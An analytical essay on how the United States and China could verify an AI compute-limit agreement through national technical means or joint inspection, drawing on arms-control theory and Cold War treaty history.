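# Verifying an AI Arms-Control Agreement by National Technical Means, and Whether a Large Lead Makes Joint Inspection Unnecessary

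## What verification without inspectors means for AI

In arms control, verification is a state's judgement of whether another state is keeping its side of an agreement. Monitoring is collecting the information for that judgement, such as satellite photographs, intercepted signals, trade records and informants' reports. Two governments can agree on everything a photograph of a new building shows and still disagree about whether the building is a breach.

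States can monitor one another in two broad ways. National technical means (NTM) are a state's own ways of watching another without access to its territory, classically satellites, radar and the interception of signals. In joint verification, the inspected state cooperates by admitting inspectors, exchanging data or letting foreigners install measuring devices in its buildings. Two governments that wanted to limit artificial intelligence would have to decide whether NTM would be enough and, if not, how much joint verification they need.

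*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods along roughly these lines. It classes five as NTM: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. This stretches the term, since whistleblowers are people and some of the data on electricity grids would have to come from espionage. A better name for the group is "unilateral verification", which means judging compliance only from what a party gathers itself, whether by satellite, through human sources or by breaking into computers. The other five methods need somebody's consent. Inspectors visit data centres, chip factories or AI developers, or the chips automatically report their location or any forbidden use.

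The line between the two is not always clear. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, backs a bill in Congress that would require location checks on AI chips to stop smuggling. Congress can impose that requirement on an American chipmaker without China's agreement.

### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can miss a violation or accuse a state that is complying, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. When violations are rare, even a fairly accurate method can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a country has 200 large buildings that might be secret data centres, and exactly one of them is. Suppose also that foreign analysts have a 90% chance of flagging the real one and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average they will wrongly flag about ten buildings, and the chance that any particular flagged building is the secret data centre is about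 one in twelve.

Inspections would let the analysts' government ask to visit the flagged buildings. Without them, it has to either keep watching or make an accusation that is probably false. A false accusation can wreck a working agreement, and giving evidence for it in public may expose the source.

No method catches everything, so negotiators aim for something weaker. Adequate verification means detecting a violation large enough to matter in time to respond to it. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning that is "early and reliable", where early means before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Three lengths of time decide whether a warning is early enough. The detection lag runs from the start of a violation until the other side is confident of it. Then comes however long a response takes. The breakout time is how long the violator needs, from the start of cheating, to reach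 the capability that the agreement was meant to prevent. Verification comes in time if

detection lag + response time < breakout time.

With AI, detection has a firm deadline because a trained model is a file that its owner can copy. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a regime which detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information rather than warning.

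Technical evidence can narrow the range of doubt a government should accept, but it can't settle how much to accept. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, draws this lesson from the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, where Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Negotiators of a compute limit would similarly haggle over how big a secret run monitors must be able to catch, with what probability, and how fast.

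### Why most proposals limit computing power

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Developers set the weights in a training run, which lasts weeks or months. Thousands of specialised chips work through a huge body of text, images or practice problems, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's outputs. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. "Compute" is the general word for this resource, measured in either chips or operations. Wasil and colleagues gave about 10^25 FLOP as the scale of the most powerful models of 2024.

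Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 30,000 chips working for a little over three months. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, the site draws about 42 megawatts, around as much as 35,000 American homes.

A big training run leaves traces because it needs chips, which come from a small number of factories, along with power and a way to remove heat. This evidence starts to appear before the model is finished, which is one reason Daley thinks training compute is a defensible target for verification in the near term. Algorithms and data, the other main ingredients of AI, leave no comparable traces. A better algorithm may be a few pages of code or an idea in a researcher's head, and training data fits on disks that a courier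 can carry. IFP calls compute a crucial and observable input, and the only one of the three to which policy can durably shape access.

Governments care about capability, and compute is becoming a less reliable measure of it, partly because better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. IFP reports that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. If that holds, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today will take 10^25 next year and 10^24 the year after. The number of chips needed would fall from 30,000 to 3,000 and then to 300, which would fit in one room. A fixed threshold would allow increasingly capable models to stay below it, while lowering the threshold each year to keep up would require monitors to find smaller and smaller sites.

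Capability can also grow without a new training run. Developers can give a finished model more computation when it is used, so that it reasons longer before it answers, and Daley notes that this can add new abilities. Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of somebody else's better one, takes far less compute than training the original did. A state could also steal a model's weights. IFP says that well-resourced state-backed hackers can already do this and that AI companies cannot currently prevent it. A compute limit would not count the compute used to train the stolen model.

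### An example agreement

From here on, the argument uses an example agreement in which the United States and China each promise to declare in advance any training run above 10^26 operations, and to carry out no run of that size unless the other side can monitor it. The example adapts a reference case from Daley, who left the quantity open. The figure of 10^26 is illustrative, but President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required American developers to report training runs above the same threshold.

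This modest agreement gives each country notice of what the other is doing without requiring either to stop building larger models. Daley considers it plausible only if both countries expect development to continue and neither believes that a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly. Both must also believe that the harm from an emergency race, which a nasty surprise might set off, would outweigh the benefits of secrecy.

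The threshold is low compared with current plans. IFP cites a projection from the Electric Power Research Institute that a single training run could need between 4 and 14 gigawatts by 2030. The 42-megawatt site calculated above is about a hundredth of the low end of that range. A low threshold covers more of the dangerous work but makes the monitors' search harder.

Daley's version includes extensive joint verification. National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and request access to a site when the evidence looked wrong. The example agreement makes the same promise but leaves the verification arrangements open, because the question is how many of them a state could do without.

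Treating the agreement as a deal between two countries is also a simplification, because some of the chips are in other countries. IFP reports that, according to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, then China's best model, on advanced Nvidia chips that it accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A verifier who counted only data centres in China would have missed that training run.

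### What a verifier must establish

To check the example agreement, a verifier must establish both that the other state has no large undeclared sites and that its declared sites do only what the agreement allows. Wasil and colleagues consider nearly the same two problems, unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. Even perfect knowledge of every declared site is worth little if the other state has a covert project, meaning AI work that breaches the agreement using chips or sites that nobody declared.

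Unilateral methods matter most for finding undeclared sites, because inspectors can't visit a site until someone has identified it. This is why IFP, which wants a large programme of cooperative verification technology, also wants US intelligence agencies to use intercepted signals, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and chip supply chain records to track where foreign rivals keep large quantities of compute. According to IFP, cooperative checks only work if each party is highly confident that the other has declared all its big data centres.

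Declared sites pose a different difficulty because the same cluster may train a model this month, answer customers' questions the next, and do intelligence or military work on the side. Daley explains that a monitor checking whether a run stayed under the threshold might want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are, what crosses the network and what the training job consists of. Much of that is secret for good reasons. Even a person in the building would not see it, and Wasil and colleagues expect that inspections could catch a forbidden training run only if the chips kept some log of their activity.

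A violator can also split one run across several declared sites. If five sites each contribute 2.5 × 10^25 operations to the same model, each stays at a quarter of the threshold, but the run as a whole exceeds it by a quarter. Monitors already know where the sites are, so to detect the violation they have to work out that the five jobs belong to one run.

IFP describes none of the tools for cooperative verification as mature and estimates that, on some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. It thinks governments that wanted a reliable deal today would probably have to fall back on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down. If a deal came before the technology was ready, intelligence agencies would probably play a large part in certifying the other side's compliance. Governments in a hurry would therefore have to rely on unilateral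 verification, whether or not it is better than cooperative verification.

### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement of this kind, though they have talked about AI a good deal, as has the industry.

In July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that gathered 1,171 signatures and later more than 1,300. The signers asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. Those tools would surely include verification, but the statement does not provide for it.

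Company leaders followed in September. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on Saturday 12 September urging companies to slow frontier development, and that major developers backed the call. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) also reports that the heads of some of the largest AI companies joined the call. These appeals came from private people and firms and bind no government, so they give one state nothing to verify about another.

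The two governments held a three-day summit in Washington later that month and announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", its preferred name for AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, observes that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and do not amount to arms control. Lonergan treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps rivals take to try to make accidents and misreadings less likely.

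Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human was involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. In People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the article does not mention military decisions. Neither account mentions verification. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

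The promise would be very hard to check from outside in any case, because satellite photographs would look the same whether an officer or a program approved a strike. The United States also seems to have little interest in binding rules. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

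### Two questions that people run together

Some people argue that a country far enough ahead in AI has no need of inspectors. The claim mixes up two questions.

One question is whether the leading state needs inspections for its own safety, which depends on the inequality given earlier. If the rival starts far behind (IFP estimates the US capability lead at about eight months), a covert project may take so long to become dangerous that even slow and patchy intelligence would catch it in time. The leader could then tolerate a fair amount of doubt about whether the rival is complying.

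The other question is whether an agreement that both states would sign needs inspections. Such an agreement would have to satisfy the state that is behind, which would worry about a secret training run by the leader because the leader is closer to a decisive capability. American satellites would not help Beijing detect such a run. The leader may also be unwilling to take part. Daley points out that if a large lead brings a durable and decisive advantage, warning the other side weakens that advantage, so the leader would have no incentive to join in monitoring. Although a large lead makes inspections less necessary for American safety, it could make an agreement harder to reach, with or without inspectors.

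## What theory says about the trade-off between detection and disclosure

Rival states could settle almost any doubt about an arms agreement by letting each other's inspectors go anywhere, but they very rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspectors would learn more than whether the other side is complying. Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons, for example, can also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off, and they use a mathematical model to work out when it makes an agreement impossible.

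### The model

One state in the model can build a new weapon, and the other watches it. They bargain over something in dispute, such as territory, round after round. In each round, the watching state either offers a settlement or takes a costly action, which could be war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If it makes an offer, the arming state chooses whether to let monitors in, whether to accept the offer, and whether to spend money on the weapon. One round of spending has only a small chance of producing the weapon. Once the weapon exists, both states know about it, and the watching state has to offer better terms.

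At the start of the next round, the watching state may find out about any spending. If the arming state has stayed closed, the watching state has to rely on spies, intercepts and satellites. Its chance of finding out is higher if the arming state has opened up by admitting inspectors, reporting data or not hiding its activities. The trade-off comes from the assumption that opening up can also give the watching state an advantage in a war or an arms race.

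Without an agreement, the arming state arms and stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, as Coe and Vaynman explain in the paper's online appendix. It isn't trying to hide the arming, which both states know about. A state that is keeping its promises can also turn inspectors away to avoid being weakened, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

An agreement without inspectors works only if the arming state does at least as well by complying as by cheating. Coe and Vaynman's condition for this is

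δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A round of secret spending costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, the arming state gets W, the value of a conflict fought with the new weapon, instead of V, its payoff under punishment. The left-hand side is what cheating puts at risk. S is the two states' combined gain from the agreement, which the watching state can use to reward compliance. The arming state loses that reward if the spending succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if the spending fails and the watching state detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, which is below one, makes the next round count for less than the current one.

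Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. First, Coe and Vaynman leave out false alarms. They say a modest rate would not change the character of their results, but the more common false alarms are, the harder an agreement is to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. A search for hidden data centres could produce many false alarms. Second, Coe and Vaynman assume that a state with a new weapon will reveal it to gain bargaining power. A state with a powerful secret AI model might instead keep quiet and use it to break into foreign networks or speed up its own research, in which case deterrence would depend entirely on monitoring.

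### How good detection has to be

A much cruder calculation, which does not appear in Coe and Vaynman's paper, shows how the required quality of monitoring depends on the stakes. Let G be what a state gains if it cheats and gets away with it, L what it loses if the other side catches it, and p the probability of getting caught. On average, cheating brings (1 − p)G − pL. This is zero or less, so that cheating doesn't pay, when

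p ≥ G/(G + L).

If G is 2 and L is 8, monitors need to catch only 20% of violations. These values might describe a few extra missiles in a large arsenal, which would bring little advantage and a strong response. If G is 9 and L is 1, monitors need to catch 90%. When governments think a technology is decisive, the required detection rate rises because successful cheating is more valuable and may also leave the cheater strong enough to withstand punishment.

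The probability p is the chance of detecting a violation at any point while the other side can still respond to it. To reach 90% over a three-month training run, monitors would need about a 54% chance of detection each month. If the violator must first spend nine months building the site, monitors have twelve months, and about 17.5% a month is enough. These figures assume that the chance of detection each month is independent of earlier months, which is optimistic, since a disguise that works in January will probably still work in February.

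The discussion so far assumes that cheating is attractive, but *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper that opposes a race to build artificial superintelligence, argues that a state has no reason to cheat if it believes the other is complying, because a race could lead to war or to an AI that nobody controls. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same. Even very imperfect verification could provide that much confidence.

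This argument depends mostly on the assumed payoffs. A government that expected to keep control of its superintelligence would value racing alone at far more than 2, and might value it at more than 10. The argument is also weaker for the example agreement, because a secret run slightly above 10^26 operations is much less risky than a superintelligence project. A government could reasonably expect to gain from such a run.

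### A floor and a ceiling

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the temptation to cheat can't by itself prevent an agreement. If inspections revealed only whether the inspected state was arming, the two states could always make a deal that saved them both the cost of an arms race, even over a weapon that was quick to build and decisive once built. With good enough monitoring, a state that cheats on the agreement is no better off than one that arms openly without an agreement, because its rival finds out just as soon and responds just as fast.

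Real inspections reveal more than whether a state is cheating, so transparency has both a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the lowest probability of detection that deters cheating. The ceiling is the most openness the inspected state can safely allow. Above it, the watching state would learn so much that it would gain more by breaking the agreement, either to attack or to build up its own arms, than by keeping it. A deal is possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling. If intelligence alone reaches the floor, the states don't need inspectors and the ceiling doesn't matter.

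Suppose that intelligence alone would catch 60% of violations, and that the inspected state can safely accept inspections that raise this to at most 80%. Intelligence is then more than enough for the modest weapon, which has a floor of 20%. No deal is possible for the decisive technology, which has a floor of 90%. Even if more intrusive inspections could catch 95% of violations, the inspected state could not safely accept them.

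Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how badly a government can misread another's resistance to inspection. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the obstructed visits were to Saddam Hussein's palaces or to sites of the Special Security Office. That office hid the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials nevertheless took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it had weapons to hide.

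This is good evidence that the trade-off existed. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without it there would have been no war in 2003, but that holds only if Washington wanted Saddam gone mainly because of the weapons. They also examine the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War, and point out that their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though nobody knows how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement*, as New Books Network (2026) summarises it, argues that domestic politics matters too, because uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

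The example agreement would bind two states, and the appendix extends the model to this case. Without inspectors, each state needs good enough intelligence on the other, while a severe trade-off on either side can rule out an agreement with inspectors. The floor for that intelligence may be very different for each state, since G is probably larger for the leader, which is closer to a decisive capability. Coe and Vaynman's formula makes this difference easier to accommodate, because it compares the two states' combined temptation to cheat with the total benefit of the agreement. The states could give a larger share of that benefit to whichever of them has more to gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside, which would help Beijing watch Washington.

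### What access gives away

Some technologies leave a wide gap between the least monitoring that would detect violations (the floor) and the most a state can accept without disclosing too much (the ceiling), while others leave none. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the difference with two variables. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert a civilian version into a military one. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, verification needs closer monitoring, which raises the floor.

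Integration is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use the technology. It lowers the ceiling, because inspecting a widely used technology reveals many things outside the agreement. An inspector checking that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones may learn how many military drones the country could produce in wartime, and which buildings to bomb. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns much less about the rest of the country's forces.

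Vaynman and Volpe applied these ideas to 24 military technologies. Some appear more than once because they changed over time, which makes 29 cases.

| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles from 1970, satellites before 1970 | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear material, chemical weapons | Some agreements, either narrow or with intrusive inspections |
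| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, relying on intelligence alone or on restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites from 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom row the "dead zone". Its one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no standing international system of verification.

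A technology can move between rows. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American analysts were confident they could spot an orbiting bomb. By the 1980s armies and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections could create an unacceptable risk by disclosing information. Soviet long-range missiles, by contrast, became much easier to tell apart from space rockets. The two had used similar launch pads, but from the late 1960s the Soviet Union put its missiles in underground silos.

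The dataset supports the theory best at the extremes, which contain only seven cases. In the two middle rows, the theory predicts difficulties that states can sometimes overcome, so both success and failure can fit the theory. For example, Vaynman and Volpe treat the failed 1964 American-Soviet talks on a missile freeze as consistent with their prediction.

### Where AI data centres fall

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect military and civilian systems to look alike from outside, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. They also expect AI to spread through so many products and weapons that access to one system would reveal a lot about others. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, similarly calls it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap (NIPP 2026). It describes AI competition as a contest over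 inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent.

The example agreement would count computing power, though, and Vaynman and Volpe's data has little bearing on it because they excluded components such as microprocessors, along with means of production. They think most of the excluded technologies would belong in the dead zone, but also that states have had little to gain from limiting them. The absence of past agreements is therefore weak evidence about chips.

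Monitors of the example agreement also have to make different distinctions from the one that Vaynman and Volpe's scale measures. An undeclared training run above the threshold is a violation whether its purpose is military or civilian, so monitors have to distinguish a large data centre from other buildings, and a forbidden run from other work. The data centre is easier to identify because of the power and cooling it needs.

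The work inside a data centre is much harder to identify. Daley compares frontier computing with missile silos, which are large and stay put, and with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre shares features with both. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could tell two outwardly identical missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. They know of no comparable measurement that would show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Verifying a compute limit requires less, since the number of operations a chip performs is a physical quantity. But neither a satellite nor an inspector looking at the chip can measure it.

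Integration depends on who uses the site. Inspecting a cluster that serves a laboratory, its customers and an intelligence agency would reveal a lot, including how quickly the country could bring more computing power into use. Even an inspector who only counts chips might learn what security systems protect them, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). States could limit what inspections reveal by separating these uses. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart propose keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, and think this could be done in one to two years.

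*The Manhattan Trap* concludes from similar reasoning that superintelligence is an easier target for arms control than AI in general. A superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which would stand out, and states could run their military AI elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or need far less computing power. A more immediate difficulty is that companies also want enormous data centres for ordinary business, so size alone doesn't show what a site is for. Another is that the example agreement would cover sites of around 42 megawatts, which are far smaller than the largest.

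Finding a hidden data centre is therefore a bit like finding a warship under construction. The technology has many uses, but the object is fairly distinctive, so monitors can look for it from outside. Checking what a declared data centre is doing falls in or near the dead zone, unless its owners have separated civilian from military work.

### How better analysis can backfire

AI's ability to analyse intelligence could make verification easier or harder. Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that the effect of a new monitoring technology depends on how it is used. If it lets states see more from outside, they can make some agreements without inspectors. If they have to use it inside each other's facilities, much depends on what Vaynman calls "demonstrable control", the ability to limit what a tool collects and prove to the other side that the limit works. A fixed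 camera does fairly well by this standard, because both sides can agree where it points and how much detail it records. Human inspectors do worse, because their hosts can take away their notes but can't stop them looking around or remembering what they saw.

Vaynman expects small satellites to make agreements more likely and AI, on balance, to make them less likely. AI can sort satellite images quickly, but a state can't easily show a rival how its software works without revealing other secrets. AI also helps a cheater fake images or design decoys that fool the other side's software. Some of Vaynman's evidence concerns the brittle image-recognition systems of the time and is now dated, but the worry about disclosure has become more serious, because a better analyst can learn more from the same data.

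Daley takes this further and describes a feedback loop. Even if each side reports only a few totals about its chip use, a series of reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in chip availability may show how reliable its computers are. Combined with power use, satellite images and job advertisements, the reports could reveal when the next model is due. A rival can also store the reports and reanalyse them years later with better AI. A government that fears this will report less, so the other side becomes less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use the uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the first government more fearful.

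Daley offers an argument rather than measurements, and a loop like this can stabilize instead of getting steadily worse. Much depends on where the states start, and progress in monitoring could destroy one agreement before it makes another possible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement requires catching at least 60% of violations. Intelligence alone catches 40%, and the inspected state can accept inspections that raise this to 70%, so an agreement with inspectors is possible. Now analysis improves, so that intelligence alone catches 50%, but each inspection also reveals more. The inspected state will now accept only inspections that raise detection to 55%, which is too low for an agreement. If analysis improves again and intelligence alone catches 65%, the states can reach an agreement without inspectors.

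This favorable outcome depends on the floor staying where it is. As AI becomes more powerful, G may rise and raise the floor, while better decoys reduce what intelligence agencies can detect.

### Whether watching from outside escapes the loop

Satellites seem to avoid the trade-off between detection and disclosure. Vaynman argues that they photograph a rival's bases with or without an agreement, so using the pictures to check compliance exposes nothing new. *The Manhattan Trap* makes the same argument about the construction of giant data centres. In Coe and Vaynman's model this is true by assumption, because the balance of power before an agreement already reflects whatever each state can learn from outside.

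I find this convincing for a building that satellites would photograph anyway.

When an AI arms-control agreement depends on satellite pictures, a complying state still has secrets to protect. The more foreign software can work out from its power lines, cooling equipment and deliveries, the more reason it has to cover them up. Its rival can't tell whether the covers hide an innocent secret or a violation, as happened with Iraq. The rival therefore spends more on intelligence, which gives the complying state even more reason to hide things. The two states can promise not to conceal their data centres from each other. But Coe and Vaynman count leaving activities uncovered as a form of cooperation, so the promise brings back the trade-off between detection and disclosure.

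The watching state has secrets to protect as well. If it catches a violation with a spy satellite or an intercept, it may have to explain how before allies believe it. Vaynman notes that the violator may then learn to block the method. Commercial satellite images help because a government can publish them without revealing what its own satellites can do.

Monitoring from outside also includes methods far more intrusive than photography. Daley accepts that safeguards on cooperative monitoring can't restrict what intelligence agencies infer from other sources, which may include computers they have hacked. Vaynman raises a related concern about networked factories, where the same access allows spying or sabotage. Two governments can at least negotiate which rooms inspectors enter and what they take away. A hacker who enters an AI company's network to check the size of a training run may also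 be able to copy the model's weights, and a company that discovers the break-in may be unable to tell which the hacker came for.

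## What past treaties show about relying on intelligence alone

The United States and the Soviet Union verified their first nuclear arms treaties without inspectors, using satellites, radar and radio receivers. Their experience is the best available evidence of how far an agreement can rely on NTM alone, although it comes mostly from one pair of rivals and one class of weapons.

### The missile gap

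In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear in February 1959 by boasting that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, reports that the agency's analysts accepted the boast as fact that June.

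They had little else to go on. In early 1960 they still had not identified a single site where the Soviet Union had deployed ICBMs. They did know about test flights. By August 1959 they had counted 25, where an expert panel had expected 30 to 40, and the panel concluded that Moscow was not running a crash programme. But to project the number of launchers, the agencies had to guess at the output of one or two factories. Parkinson and Potter compare the projections of February 1960 with the true numbers:

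| Date | Actual launchers | Main estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The main estimate of deployed Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The analysts did not know that Moscow had chosen to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better design. Continued tests of the old missile looked like preparation for deploying it in large numbers.

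The first successful American photographic satellite flew in August 1960. A year later, the agencies' estimates of current Soviet strength still ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, according to a CIA memorandum published by the State Department. The agencies then agreed on 10 to 25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the true figure was 91. The Air Force dissented and forecast about 250. Parkinson and Potter credit spies and intercepted communications as well as photographs for the improved estimates.

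The agencies got this right with good coverage of only a little over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Analysts knew what to look for because launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the test ranges. Half the territory is also a large enough sample to estimate the size of a force of hundreds of launchers. A force of 140 launchers, at eight to a complex, would have filled 17 or 18 complexes, and the analysts should have seen about nine. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected.

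Sampling is much less effective for the example agreement, because a single secret data centre may be enough to violate it. A search that covers half the likely places has about an even chance of missing that data centre.

### Leaving out what nobody could see

The test-ban talks had stalled over inspections for years before the final dispute about whether to allow three or seven. Gleason, a space policy specialist at the Aerospace Corporation, notes that in 1961 the United States and Britain wanted 20 inspections a year and Moscow would accept three. The Western governments wanted inspectors because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed to ban only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where both sides thought they could already detect an explosion. The negotiators then finished the treaty in ten days,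 with no verification provisions.

This is the clearest example of a treaty that governments limited to what their sensors could detect. Underground tests therefore remained legal, and both countries continued them for more than 25 years. A compute agreement could have the same problem. If governments limited only training runs that needed a building big enough for satellites to find, developers would have a reason to work in smaller buildings.

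The first treaties on nuclear delivery systems also set limits on things that satellites could count. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Interim Agreement that capped launchers for long-range missiles, and the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, which limited defences against those missiles. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended areas, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles at the launch sites in each. It did not limit how many interceptors a country kept in storage. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, explains that satellites gave an adequate picture in this period because nuclear systems were large and stayed in one place.

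Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each side would use its own national technical means to check compliance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means, which is known as a non-interference clause, and not to impede them through deliberate concealment. The concealment ban did not require either side to change "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". The Interim Agreement contained the same promises. Officials from both countries would meet in a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss anything that looked ambiguous.

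Neither treaty explains what national technical means are. *Technology and politics*, a mid-1980s study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found no definition in any of the treaties that depended on them, even though the negotiators had defined far more trivial terms in meticulous detail. The United States did not want to list its secret methods, and feared that an incomplete list would leave the methods it left out unprotected. Americans who took part in the talks thought the Soviet Union did not want to legitimise US listening posts in third countries. Without a definition, both sides could adopt new sensors without renegotiating, but they could also disagree about which sensors the treaty protected.

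An AI agreement that copied these clauses would have the same gaps. Companies already build data centres with solid walls and roofs, so an exemption for current construction practices would let them keep the contents hidden. A government can fairly easily keep a promise not to interfere with satellites, since they pass overhead whatever it does. Extending that promise to hacking would require it to leave its own networks open, which no government is likely to accept.

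### Making weapons easier to count

By the late 1970s, the two countries wanted to limit things that were harder to see. Many missiles could now carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and satellite images could not show how many warheads were inside a closed silo. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, dealt with this through counting rules. If a country had ever tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted as holding such a missile, whatever it actually held.

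The negotiators also agreed to make weapons easier to tell apart from the outside. The Soviet Union promised to alter 31 tanker aircraft, built on the same design as one of its bombers, so that satellite images would show they couldn't do a bomber's job. Both countries agreed not to put shelters over missile silos if the shelters impeded verification. They also exchanged figures, with the Soviet Union declaring 1,398 ICBM launchers and the United States 1,054. SALT II therefore already included some joint verification, although neither country had to admit inspectors.

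The counting rule translates quite well to AI. Under the example agreement, governments could treat every cluster able to perform 10^26 operations in three months as if it were doing so, and require a declaration. Monitors would then not have to work out what the chips were doing. But the rule would also cover many commercial data centres that never train a large model, whereas missile silos were rarely used for anything except missiles.

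Checking some of SALT II's limits required information that photographs could not provide. A missile counted as a new type if it differed from existing ones by more than five percent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight, which is roughly the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them. American analysts estimated throw-weight from intercepted telemetry, the radio signals that a missile sends to its engineers during a test. Telemetry also helped them judge the missile's accuracy, which SALT II did not limit and the Soviet military wanted to keep secret.

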